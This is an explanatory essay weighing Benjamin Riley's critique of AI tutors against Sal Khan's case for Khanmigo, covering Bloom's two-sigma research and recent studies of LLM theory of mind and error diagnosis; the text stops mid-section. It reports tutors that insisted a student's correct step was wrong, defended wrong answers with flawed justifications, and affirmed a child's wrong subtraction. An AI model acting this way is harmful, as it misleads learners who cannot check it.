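# Benjamin Riley's critique of AI tutors, Khanmigo and Sal Khan's "Brave New Words"

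## Sal Khan's case for an AI tutor for every student

Sal Khan, founder of the free online learning site Khan Academy, argues that chatbots can give every student a personal tutor. His organisation launched a chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, in March 2023. Benjamin Riley, a critic of educational technology who runs the small organisation Cognitive Resonance, replies that a chatbot does not understand what a student is thinking and spares students the effort that learning requires. He also argues that schools adopted the tools before anyone had shown that they work.

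Khan came to education through tutoring. In the introduction to his 2024 book *Brave New Words*, which *Review of Brave new words* (Garlikov, 2026) quotes at length, he recounts that he began helping a young cousin, Nadia, with mathematics by phone and instant message around 2002, while working as a hedge-fund analyst. Word spread through the family, and within a year he was teaching nearly a dozen cousins. He wrote practice software that let them fill gaps at their own pace and let him track what each had mastered, and he later added video lessons on YouTube. By 2009 his site drew 50,000 learners a month. In the book he counts more than 150 million learners, in over fifty languages.

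ASCD's *Benjamin Riley* describes a career in law and policy and does not mention classroom teaching. Riley was a deputy attorney general for California and did research on New Zealand's schools. He then spent five years as policy director of NewSchools Venture Fund, which finances new models of schooling, according to The 74's *Benjamin Riley*. In 2015 he founded Deans for Impact, which he led for eight years. The nonprofit enlists the deans of university education schools to bring findings from cognitive science into teacher training. He launched Cognitive Resonance in 2024. In the launch post, *Building Human Knowledge to Halt AI Hype*, he wrote that its purpose is to help people understand both human cognition and generative AI, which he regards as a useful tool with predictable limits.

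Khan and Riley are arguing about a kind of program called a large language model, or LLM. Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To produce a reply, the program predicts a word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. ChatGPT and Khanmigo both work this way. Khan Academy built Khanmigo on GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. An AI tutor, in this sense, is a chatbot set up to guide a student through a subject in conversation, usually by asking questions instead of giving answers. Its only information about a particular student is what it receives as input: the student's messages, the exercise on the screen, and any records the surrounding software adds.

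The dispute also depends on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and others. Rabkina notes in *Analogical Theory of Mind* that most typically developing children master it by age five. Teachers use it constantly. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a teacher will suspect that the pupil added the numerators and then the denominators, and will give a different explanation than if the pupil had miscopied a number. In Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024), Riley argues that teachers need at least a rough picture of each student's thinking, and that LLMs cannot form one.

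### The argument of *Brave New Words*

Khan's case starts with class size. He told Young (2024), in *Should Chatbots Tutor?*, that one teacher has perhaps 30 students, all at different levels, and cannot attend to each of them. Families with money have always dealt with this by hiring tutors. Khan says many of Khan Academy's early users were students who treated the site as the tutor their families could not afford. But the site offered only the usual materials of personalized learning, in which software fits the pace and content to each student. These were videos and exercises, and a video cannot respond when a student is confused by it.

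Khan wants to replace it with a tutor like the one Alexander the Great had in Aristotle, whom the student trusts, who has "an intimate sense of what they know and what they don't know", and who uses whatever motivates the student. This tutor would also report to the adults. In one passage of the book, Khan imagines an AI's report to a teacher on a student's essay. The AI says that it and the student worked on the essay for about four hours, and that the student had trouble finding a thesis until some leading questions helped. It gives the essay a B plus under the teacher's rubric and attaches a breakdown.

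Young suggested to Khan that this leaves the teacher with rather little to do. Khan answered that university professors already get such help from graduate students, and that schoolteachers envy them. He estimated that an assistant that could draft lesson plans, tutor students and do preliminary grading would save a teacher 10 to 15 hours a week, with the teacher still in charge. Boulhrir (2025), in *Book Review*, interprets the book similarly, with AI taking over routine tasks so that teachers have more time for mentoring and designing lessons.

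Cheating dominated the news about ChatGPT in schools in early 2023. Khan argues that students will cheat less if schools give them a reliable tool built for learning. Cardoso-Silva, who reviewed the book in July 2024, found that vision attractive but pointed out that students also have general-purpose chatbots, without Khanmigo's restraints, on their phones and in their office software.

John Bailey, a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who endorses Khan's vision, gives probably the best explanation of why the promise of AI tutors should turn out differently from earlier promises about computers in schools. In *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2024), he argues that books and the internet gave people access to information, but someone still had to interpret and apply it. Generative AI gives them access to something like expertise on demand, and a student who is stuck on a problem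 lacks expertise more often than information.

The book offers less proof. Khan relies on pilot studies, feedback from pilot programmes and Khan Academy's own data, and Boulhrir credits him with being open about their limitations. To support the claim that a tutor for every student would transform results, Khan cites research on human tutors.

### Bloom's two sigmas

That research is a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom claimed that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above students in an ordinary class. A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how spread out scores are, and researchers use it to compare the effects of different teaching methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of two standard deviations takes an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 98th. (Khan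 mistakenly writes "96th" in the book.) No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* illustrates the scale with a year group of a couple of hundred, in which the average students would all rise to the standard of the very best.

Bloom called this a problem because no school system could pay for a tutor for each child. He challenged educators to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well. Khan took up the challenge by name in his 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. He predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" and said it might turn Bloom's problem into an opportunity.

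Tutoring normally achieves much less than two sigmas, however. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, went back to Bloom's sources and compared them with the wider literature. Two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik had pooled 65 studies of tutoring and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, which would lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Only one of the 65, a dissertation with 32 tutored students, reported two sigmas. A 2020 review by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan examined 96 randomized studies and found an average gain of 0.37, with no study reaching two.

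Bloom's figure came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in the 4th, 5th and 8th grades to one of three conditions for three weeks: ordinary whole-class teaching, tutoring, or "mastery learning", which is whole-class teaching plus quizzes, corrections and further quizzes. The tutored children really did finish two standard deviations ahead of the ordinary class. Von Hippel admires the experiments, but he gives several reasons why the gain was so large:

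- The subjects were probability and cartography, chosen because the children had never met them, and the test covered only those three weeks. In the 1982 review, tutoring gained 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broad standardized ones.
- A tutored child who scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz (90 percent in Burke's study) got corrections and a fresh quiz, which by Burke's account helped add about an hour of instruction a week.
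- The tutors had special training in giving feedback, asking leading questions and offering encouragement.
- Tutoring replaced the class altogether, where most real programmes add it on top.

Children in the mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and they beat the ordinary class by about 1.1 standard deviations. That leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring itself, on a narrow test. So about half of the famous gain of two standard deviations came from testing and feedback, which practice software can provide without conversation.

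Khan's case does not depend on a gain of two sigmas, though. Saga Education, a well-regarded programme in Chicago high schools, gave students a trained human tutor for 45 minutes a day, two students at a time. It raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. Khanmigo cost $99 a year when von Hippel wrote. If a chatbot produced the same gain, it would do so at about a fortieth of the price, and von Hippel thinks that a third of a standard deviation, achieved cheaply and on a large scale, would be "a huge triumph". He also noted that, as of spring 2024, nobody had published evidence on the effects of chatbot tutoring.

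### How Khanmigo worked

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to Khan to propose a collaboration. Khan had tried and failed to get an earlier model, GPT-3.5, to tutor by asking questions. GPT-4 needed only a short instruction to act as a Socratic tutor, treat Khan as the student and not give him answers. Khan Academy's staff then spent six or seven months turning this into a product called Khanmigo. *Con Academy* (Bilbro, 2025) explains that the name is a play on *conmigo*, Spanish for "with me".

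In the version Khan showed in the TED talk, the chatbot appears beside an ordinary Khan Academy exercise and receives both the exercise and the student's work, so the student need not describe the problem. It responds to a request for the answer with a question about the next step, and to a mistake with a request to explain the reasoning. In Khan's example, an algebra exercise, the student had to multiply both terms in brackets, a 9 and a 2m, by the −2 in front. The chatbot suggested that the student had probably not done so. Khan said that the program could "divine what is probably the misconception in that student's mind", as an excellent tutor would. Riley disputes this claim, which goes much further than saying that the program can spot a wrong answer.

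At an OpenAI researcher's suggestion, Khan Academy had the model write a note, hidden from the student, before each reply. In the note that Khan put on screen, the model wrote that the student's answer differed from its own, and that it should ask how the student got to that step rather than announce a mistake. This helps because an LLM builds each word on the text before it, so a solution already written out gives it a better basis for its reply. Khan said that accuracy "went up dramatically" but gave no figures. The procedure compares the student's answer with the model's, so if the model has the sum wrong, a student who has it right will be asked to explain an error that isn't there.

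Khan showed uses beyond mathematics. Khanmigo could explain why only one of two clouds moved in a student's animation program, take turns with a child writing a ghost story two sentences at a time, or argue the other side in a debate about student debt. A student in India who was reading *The Great Gatsby* asked Khanmigo, playing Gatsby, about the green light, and apologised at the end for taking up Gatsby's time. Teachers could turn off the tutoring mode, and the program would then explain answers outright and help them plan lessons.

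The safeguards relied on adult oversight. Teachers and parents could read a child's chats. Separate moderation software emailed an adult if it detected something inappropriate in a conversation, and Khan Academy limited each person's daily use of the chatbot, according to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*.

### The limits Khan stated himself

When Young interviewed him in June 2024, Khan was promoting the idea hard but also qualifying it a good deal. In a video that had just gone viral, his 15-year-old son, Imran, was tutored on triangles by a new OpenAI model that could speak and see what he drew. Khan acknowledged that Imran, who had taken calculus in seventh grade, was only pretending not to know what a hypotenuse was. Khan expected Khanmigo to have the same abilities in a year or 18 months.

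Khan said that AI could not yet do a tutor's full job but could "already do parts of it." It could not yet write practice exercises that were free of errors and matched school standards. He said the technology was improving so fast that much of what seemed like science fiction would be real in about two years. He called teaching the safest job of all, because someone has to be in the room to keep students on task and form a relationship with them.

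Khan's most important concession was that most students would not seek out an AI tutor on their own. Dan Meyer, who writes about mathematics teaching and works for the curriculum company Amplify, had argued that AI tutors might suit a small share of students while most need a human relationship. Khan largely agreed. He said that perhaps 10 or 15 percent of students had kept enough curiosity to go to the AI on their own, and that for them it would be a playground. The rest were broadly disengaged, he said, and teachers would have to bring them to it, for instance by assigning activities that use the AI. He had seen the same thing with human tutors. Many students who hear about the free live Zoom tutoring at Schoolhouse.world, a nonprofit he is involved in, never come.

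Khanmigo's original design fits poorly with the appeal to Bloom. The children in Anania's and Burke's experiments did not have to seek out a tutor, because the tutor taught them the whole lesson. Khanmigo, as first designed, waited for a student to type something. In March 2025 Khan told an audience that 80 to 85 percent of students did not know how to ask it questions or engage with it, though he thought the tool could prompt them and teach them to be more forthcoming (Computer History Museum, *Sal Khan on AI + Education*, 2025). A year later, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he conceded that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped, and described a redesign in which the chatbot no longer waits for the student to ask.

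## Riley's case against chatbot tutors

Riley published his main objections in an Education Next essay in April 2024, the month before *Brave New Words* came out, and he does not seem to have reviewed the book later. He was responding to the programme Khan had set out in his TED talk, the product Khan Academy was marketing to schools, and a video demonstration Khan made that spring. John Warner, a friend of Riley's, criticised the book in the sceptical half of his forum with Bailey. Warner disputes the future Khan predicts, whereas Riley starts from how people learn and asks whether a program that predicts text can help them learn as a tutor does.

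Riley bases his argument on cognitive science. In an interview on the My EdTech Life podcast, *Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*, he confirmed that he had never been a classroom teacher and described himself as an advocate for good teaching.

### Working out what a student thinks

Riley argues that teachers need theory of mind both to understand students' mistakes and to infer what prior knowledge a student is using to make sense of a new idea. He adds that, according to emerging research, people develop this ability by talking and cooperating with others, as children do all day at school.

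Riley argues that an LLM only predicts text, so neither ChatGPT nor Khanmigo can form anything close to a robust picture of what is in a student's head. He calls the exchange between a student who offers reasons and a program that generates text "an illusion of a conversation".

Riley's case depends mostly on the inference that a program that predicts text cannot represent what a student believes. This inference is contested, and researchers have tested it directly. Riley hedged it in the essay, writing that no existing LLM was "presently" capable of a robust theory of mind. By August he had dropped the hedge, telling Lauraine Langreo of Education Week (2024) that an LLM has no capacity to understand that its user has a mind, or might have misconceptions.

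On the podcast he applied this to Khanmigo, which he said "can't diagnose why a student has a misconception" and cannot build on what the student knows, validate the student's efforts or foster motivation. Motivation is arguably a separate matter, since a program could diagnose an error perfectly and still fail to interest a bored 13-year-old.

### The pen and the crayon

Riley's main example is an algebra problem in which a pen and a crayon cost $2.50 together and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. The task is to find the price of each. The pen costs $2.25 and the crayon costs $0.25. If P is the price of the pen, the crayon costs P − 2, so P + (P − 2) = 2.50, which simplifies to 2P = 4.50. A tempting wrong answer is $2 for the pen and $0.50 for the crayon, but those prices differ by only $1.50.

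Riley played the student and asked Khanmigo to help him simplify the equation. He was close to the solution when Khanmigo began to question his steps. According to The 74, it eventually asked him to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, the sum that takes the equation from 2P − 2 = 2.50 to 2P = 4.50. Riley tried repeatedly to convince it that his simplification was correct, but Khanmigo kept hinting that his reasoning was off without identifying where.

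Khanmigo got the arithmetic wrong, but Riley thinks it was arguably worse that the tool appeared to be discussing his reasoning when it could not consider what he was thinking. He suggests calling this "anti-learning" because the tool corrects errors that the student is not making.

The session is good evidence that Khanmigo made mistakes in simple mathematics. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a human tutor who got the sum wrong would also have questioned a correct step. An error in the model's hidden note could also have caused the exchange, but it is unclear whether it did.

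Khanmigo's behavior after the mistake supports Riley's phrase about an illusion better than anything else in the session. When a student stands firm and gives reasons, a competent human tutor will eventually redo the sum, or at least point to the line in dispute. Khanmigo apparently did neither, and Riley's explanations made no difference.

This was only one session, and Riley expected to be accused of cherry-picking. He wrote that Khanmigo frequently struggled with simple mathematics when he used it, but that nobody had good data on how often this happened, so both sides were "arguing in the dark". He also acknowledged that the chatbot's responses vary, which means another user might type in the same problem and get sound help.

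When The 74 asked Khan Academy about errors, it sent links to two of its blog posts, in one of which it said that Khanmigo "occasionally makes mistakes, which we expected". Khan Academy also pointed out that Khanmigo now used a calculator for numerical problems instead of relying on the model's predictions. A calculator would have settled whether 2 + 2.5 is 4.5, but it would not by itself show why a student had answered 50 cents.

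### Errors that a beginner cannot catch

Khanmigo's mistake did Riley no harm, because he knows algebra. He asks readers to imagine an eighth-grader learning it for the first time. That student cannot easily tell whether the tutor's doubt is justified, and may well abandon a correct step after several hints. Riley quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of LLMs, who describes generative AI as "frequently wrong, never in doubt". Riley can hardly imagine a worse quality in an educator.

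This objection does not depend on theory of mind. It would apply to a textbook full of misprints, but a chatbot can also defend its errors when a student questions them. On the podcast, Riley said people are slow to suspect a chatbot because they are used to digital tools that give accurate results, such as calculators and spreadsheets. They extend the same trust to a program whose output is probabilistic.

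Developers usually recommend that an educator check the output. "Well, who has the time?" Riley asked in an interview with The 74. His question also applies to Khanmigo, which lets teachers read their students' chats as a safeguard. A teacher with 30 students would have to read 30 conversations and check the mathematics in each.

Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than any of Riley's others. He told The 74 that the error rate might well improve, and that schools should perhaps wait until it had. Khan wrote in 2026 that models had become far better at mathematics than the early versions he saw in August 2022. In August 2025, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Riley was still reporting errors. He wrote in Cognitive Resonance's *Reader mailbag* that the new model failed his favourite altered riddle and got American history wrong. He also thought that new models were improving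 more slowly, but later models have not borne this out.

However, better models have not automatically made tutoring products reliable. In Cognitive Resonance's *An illustrated guide to resisting "AI is inevitable" in education* (spring 2026), Riley quotes an internal document from Alpha School, a private-school company, about problems with the AI tutor in its reading app. According to the document, the tutor sometimes gave wrong answers with "convincing yet flawed justifications". In one case, it confirmed a wrong option as correct even after a user questioned the answer several times. A beginner would find this error as hard to catch as Khanmigo's earlier one of doubting a right answer.

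### The impatient teacher

Riley's argument about effort would hold even if chatbots never made mistakes. He takes it from Daniel Willingham, a cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia, who says that our minds "are not built to think". Willingham means that effortful thinking is taxing, like a workout, and that people avoid it when they can. Learning requires effortful thinking, so much of a school's work is getting students to keep doing it when they would rather not. Riley complains that technologists "just assume away that problem".

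Riley cites Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has praised LLMs as infinitely patient teachers. Riley thinks patience is the wrong thing to ask for. He wants "an impatient teacher who's going to push your thinking", one who tries to understand what the student brings to a task and then builds up the missing knowledge. He doubts that LLMs can do any of this.

In 2025, a reader described to Riley the plans of Rock Creek School, a private school due to open near Washington. Its students would find the path to a solution and then leave the calculation to software. Riley replied that children compute by hand to build knowledge, not to become good at computing by hand, and that people use ideas they already have to learn new ones. A student who skips the groundwork therefore finds each new topic harder than the last.

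Riley also thinks writing helps students develop because it is difficult. In the essay session Khan imagines in his book, the AI asks leading questions that help the student arrive at a thesis. Riley thinks struggling to find the thesis may be the most valuable part of the assignment.

This argument applies most directly to a general chatbot that will write the essay or solve the equation on request. Riley told Education Week that such tools "automate cognition for you", so the student thinks less and learns less. But Khan Academy designed Khanmigo to avoid this, and a student who works on one of its questions is thinking hard.

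Riley's case against Khanmigo therefore has to rely on the other half of his argument, that a chatbot cannot get a reluctant student to think. A student can ignore a patient chatbot without consequence, or open another tab and ask ChatGPT to solve the problem. Khan concedes that most students will not seek out an AI tutor, so he is closer to Riley on this point than Riley's remark about technologists suggests. But Khan expects teachers to push students, while Riley thinks that pushing students is a large part of tutoring.

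In his 2026 guide, Riley made the point about effort more strongly, using the term "cognitive surrender" from recent research. The researchers distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a particular task to a tool such as a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person stops evaluating and adopts the AI's judgement. This could apply to a tutor that only asks questions, since a student who abandons a correct sum because Khanmigo questioned it has adopted the AI's judgement over their own.

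### Edison, personalized learning and Gates

Riley opens his essay with Thomas Edison, who predicted in 1913 that motion pictures would make books obsolete in schools within a decade. He pairs this with Bill Gates's April 2023 forecast that within 18 months AI would "be as good a tutor as any human could be". Gates's deadline was October 2024. Four months earlier, Khan told Young that AI could not do a tutor's full job, and it is fair to say that Gates was wrong.

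Riley saw the push for personalized learning first-hand. He recalls objecting to it in the mid-2010s because he thought it did not fit what scientists know about how people think, or the role of schools in passing on a shared culture. AltSchool, a heavily funded personalized learning venture, later failed, and other efforts faded. Riley points out that nobody at the time said they were missing an intelligent chatbot. He concludes that enthusiasts are committed to a vision and will use each new technology to pursue it.

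Khan's defenders do not deny this record. In his side of the Education Next forum (2025), Bailey compares educators to Charlie Brown in *Peanuts*, who keeps trying to kick a football that Lucy always pulls away. But he argues that generative AI offers something like expertise, which earlier tools did not.

A run of failed predictions is a good reason to ask for proof, but it doesn't show that the next prediction will fail too. To argue that it will, Riley needs a cause common to the failures, and he proposes that enthusiasts keep misunderstanding how people learn. The history is what we would expect if he is right about effort and theory of mind, but otherwise Edison's mistake about film is weak evidence about chatbots.

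Riley also argues against the claim that schools must teach with AI because students will use it at work. He told Education Week that computers transformed working life but have not changed teaching very much, and that only a few students take computer science. He sees no reason to assume that AI should be treated differently.

### The demonstration with Khan's son

In a May 2024 video, Khan's son Imran used OpenAI's GPT-4o, marking his answers on an iPad with a stylus. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, sat beside him, nodding. Few students have an educator like Khan next to them while they work, and Riley commented that OpenAI's tool had been "deployed in the most favorable educational environment we can possibly imagine".

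Riley's remark quoted in The 74 is about the setting, but Khan's admission that Imran already knew the material supports Riley's case more strongly. Imran faked the mistake that GPT-4o corrected for the camera, and Khan told Young that the pretence "made a better demo". But a tutor can't show that it finds out what a student misunderstands unless the student misunderstands something.

Riley's own session has a similar weakness, since he too was an adult who knew the answer and was pretending to be a student.

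Dan Meyer, who writes about mathematics education, objected to the choice of problem. It had one diagram and a single number as its answer, and Meyer said computers have always handled such problems fairly well. He wanted to know how the chatbot would cope with more conceptual mathematics, and with an average student who is distracted and does not want to talk to it.

Khan had expected Khanmigo to match the demonstration within 18 months. Almost two years later, he wrote that the abilities Khanmigo would need to work with visuals outside a demonstration were only starting to appear. Riley had complained to The 74 that advocates blur the difference between what a tool does now and what it might do in "the hypothetical imagined future", and the video is a good example.

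### From the "middle ground" to resistance

In that July 2024 interview, Riley presented himself as a moderate. He said he was not a Luddite and called the fluency of LLMs a remarkable achievement. He wanted people to investigate the tools before pushing them into schools. "There really is a middle ground here," he said, and he was trying to occupy it.

The following month, Riley and Paul Bruno of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *Education Hazards of Generative AI* (2024), a guide for educators that explains how LLMs work and what hazards they pose in tutoring, lesson planning and assessment. Willingham was among those who commented on drafts. Riley and Bruno acknowledge that LLMs have "promising use cases" in education, and the guide's headings are measured. As summarised in Youth Today's *The Education Hazards of Generative AI*, they say that LLMs do not learn as humans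 do and do not make school content obsolete. They answer "Not like humans" when asking whether LLMs can reason, and "No one knows" when asking whether LLMs will become smarter than humans.

Riley was blunter when he spoke to Education Week on the day of publication. Tutoring children was his top concern. He said that AI tools were "absolutely not going to be effective at that" and might do harm. He didn't object to a teacher asking for a draft lesson plan, because the teacher has the experience to decide how much of it to use. He also approved of using LLMs to make materials for students who are learning English, since language models are good at translation.

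Riley, then, distinguishes users who can judge a chatbot's output from those who cannot. This is in slight tension with his complaint that nobody has time to check what chatbots write, and on the podcast he only advised teachers to be selective.

His middle ground never included tutoring, but his attitude to AI in schools as a whole changed over the next two years. In April 2025 he spoke at a large education-technology conference under a title that reversed the subtitle of Khan's book, *How AI Will Revolutionize Education*. The organisers wondered in the programme entry, ASU+GSV Summit's *AI Will Not Revolutionize Education* (2025), whether they had let "a heretic into the ed-tech temple". That July, Riley (2025) titled a post "Adopt the adversarial attitude toward AI" and wrote in its subtitle that focusing on the failures of LLMs is not cherry-picking. A year earlier he had answered the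 charge of cherry-picking by pointing to the lack of data.

By August 2025, Riley said he was working to keep AI from becoming commonplace in schools. A parent had told him that a school district was introducing AI reading tutors from kindergarten, for ten minutes a day, to make up for a shortage of people. Riley called AI tutoring "a terrible idea in general" and thought it even worse for children too young to judge whether what they hear is true. He also doubted that "guardrails" would help, because he did not know what policies would make AI good for learning and because students can get LLMs outside school. He had more hope for explaining how the tools work, which he said tends to make people who come to his workshops more cautious. He still disagreed with those who call AI a con, citing its contribution to research on protein folding.

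Riley's 2026 guide is openly a manual for opponents, with ten ways to answer someone who says that AI in education is inevitable. He cites student protests at American universities and parents' campaigns against school laptops, and he compares AI to addictive products that companies once marketed to children.

He also cites Khan, who had told Matt Barnum of the news site Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo "was a non-event" because "They just didn't use it much". Riley presents this as a change in Khan's position. The remark fits Riley's view that students avoid effort and that a patient chatbot will not make them work. It does not support his claim that AI tutors may do harm, since students who hardly use Khanmigo cannot lose much by it. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, gave Barnum a narrower explanation, which Khan had already offered in 2025: "Students aren't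 great at asking questions well."

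## Can a chatbot work out what a student is thinking?

Riley's essay moves quickly through three separate claims: that LLMs lack theory of mind, that they cannot diagnose a student's misconception, and that they cannot tutor properly without such a diagnosis. Any of these could be true while another is false. A program with no notion that people have minds could still match a wrong answer to the mistake that usually produces it, and a tutor who misreads a student may still give an explanation that helps. Riley's algebra session does not show which of the claims are true, since bad arithmetic alone could explain what went wrong.

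### Better arithmetic

DiCerbo explains in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that an LLM predicts the answer to a sum the same way it predicts any other text, and that the most likely number is sometimes wrong. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* reports that early versions of Khanmigo made errors as basic as 9 + 5 = 16. By mid-2024, Khan Academy had added a calculator that does the sum out of the student's sight and feeds the result back into the conversation.

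In *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*, the post that announced the calculator, Khan Academy also acknowledges that Khanmigo sometimes misjudged whether a student was right even when it had done the mathematics correctly. A calculator can't fix that, so Khan Academy also instructed the model to write out, before replying, all the ways the student might have reached the answer. DiCerbo reports that this helped Khanmigo follow students' steps. Its accuracy also improved when it could consult the hints and solutions that people had written for each exercise. Khan Academy gave no error rates in either post.

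The underlying models have improved much more than these patches have. In the August 2025 Cognitive Resonance mailbag where he listed GPT-5's errors, Riley also called the model "a giant dud". He was fairly certain that people would keep finding tasks that defeat next-word prediction until the tools "truly learn to reason". This has held up poorly in mathematics, where the leading models now work far beyond the school curriculum. But a tutor that solves every problem correctly can still fail to identify why a student made a mistake.

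### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologists then ask the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally believes something the child knows is false.

LLMs do well on written versions of this test, but they may have read thousands of similar stories in training and could be answering by recognising the plot. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google, 2026) uses a game to get around this. Two LLMs each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herb" is the sensible choice.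 If only the chef knows both jobs, the chef should realise that the gardener has no reason to think of cooking, and both should choose "spade". If neither knows the other's job, the neutral word "time" is best.

The team ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one frontier model in the test, chose the expected word nearly every time when both players knew each other's professions and when only one did. Most of the others chose it 20 to 30 percent of the time when only one player knew. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6 percent of the time. When neither player knew, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. Models usually failed because they treated their own private knowledge as shared. A tutor with the same fault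 would assume that a pupil already knows whatever the tutor knows.

Gemini's result calls for caution because the same model wrote the scenarios and graded the players' reasoning, and there were only ten scenarios. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Riley's flat statement in August 2024 that an LLM has no capacity to understand that its user has a mind, unless he means a kind of understanding that no performance could demonstrate.

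The game is also easier than tutoring in that each player can read in the prompt exactly who knows what, whereas a tutor has to infer what a student knows from a few lines of work.

Researchers who want to build theory of mind into tutoring software are cautious too. *Theory of Mind and Application in Educational Context* (Farhana, Zainab and colleagues, 2026) lists several common misconceptions in the field. One is that current LLMs already have genuine theory of mind, and Riley would agree that this is wrong. But another is that all social interactions require advanced theory-of-mind reasoning, and his argument relies on a similar belief.

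### Diagnosing real students' errors

It is easier to test whether LLMs can tell why a student went wrong. The best evidence comes from *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, October 2026), which used 100 moments from real online mathematics lessons in which a student had got something wrong or failed to finish. Two researchers read each transcript and chose one of six labels. Five were explanations: the student was unsure, was answering a different question, had picked the wrong operation, held a wrong mathematical idea (a "conceptual gap"), or had slipped while using the right method. The sixth was for transcripts with too little information to decide. Three current LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then did the same task.

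The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two researchers scored 0.59 against each other before they discussed their 29 disagreements and settled on a final set of labels. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against that final set. A stronger Google model set to maximum reasoning effort did no better.

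On this evidence, an LLM is roughly as good at the task as one trained person reading the same transcript, so Riley's "can't diagnose" is much too strong. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the humans' score came from before their discussion and the models' from after it. The researchers also deliberately picked many of the cases that are hardest to tell apart.

The models' mistakes fit Riley's worries better than their scores do. The models agreed with one another much more (0.76 to 0.78) than with the humans, because they all tended to diagnose conceptual gaps. When the humans had decided that nobody could tell what went wrong, the models agreed only 40 percent of the time and diagnosed a conceptual gap 35 percent of the time. In one case, a student had correctly worked out two steps of a division when the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding.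 Riley's complaint about tools that correct errors students are not making applies here, though this time arithmetic is not the cause. A tutor the researchers interviewed feared that a child repeatedly corrected in this way would start to think "I'm bad at math."

A student can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Asked for (−8) − (−5), some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer must be −3 because the numbers are negative. That answer is correct, but the same method fails on (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, looked for such cases among 20,964 written responses that came from the mathematics platform Eedi and had already been labelled by human experts. They found 343, and 71 percent of these came from two questions in which a common faulty method gives the right number.

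On 61 of these cases, Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected the faulty reasoning 84 percent of the time, against 57 percent for a small model trained specifically for the task. Gemini also wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the students whose reasoning was sound. Because right answers with faulty reasoning made up only about 1.6 percent of responses, there would be roughly four false alarms for every real detection, so a teacher couldn't use this to screen a class. A tutor talking with one student can simply ask another question, as Imran and Bulathwela suggest.

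Naming the particular misconception is harder than sorting errors into broad types. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), Lee, Woo and colleagues gave five small open models a list of 55 algebra misconceptions and asked them to identify the one behind each of 220 examples. The best model was right 55 percent of the time, compared with under 2 percent for guessing, and the worst never exceeded 26 percent. The model that was best at spotting mistakes in mixed sets of right and wrong answers was the worst at explaining them.

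Specialised training may help chatbots identify students' misconceptions. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026), Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Eedi used a fine-tuned LLM to propose plausible misconceptions from real tutoring conversations, then ranked the proposals by how well they fitted the dialogue. They report that fine-tuned models can beat larger commercial ones at this task.

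### Does a tutor need a diagnosis?

Bailey's best evidence that AI tutors can respond well to mistakes is the Bridge study, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers spent months working with four experienced mathematics teachers to identify three decisions that teachers make before responding to a mistake: what kind of error it is, what strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. Teachers then recorded these decisions for 700 excerpts from real tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade, mostly in schools serving low-income families.

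The researchers had GPT-4 write replies to the children's mistakes, with and without the experts' decisions. Other teachers compared each reply with the novice tutor's original on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4 scored 0.54 unaided and 0.95 with the experts' decisions. The 76 percent improvement that Bailey cites is the rise between those two scores, so it describes GPT-4's margin over a novice tutor, not the absolute quality of its replies. Replies written by the experts scored 1.26.

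Much of this supports Riley. On its own, GPT-4 tended to praise the student's effort or offer another look at the problem without engaging with the reasoning. When a child said that 15 − 6 was 11, it replied that this was correct. When the researchers gave it decisions picked at random, its score fell to 0.32, below its unaided score. Judging the student's situation correctly evidently matters, as Riley says.

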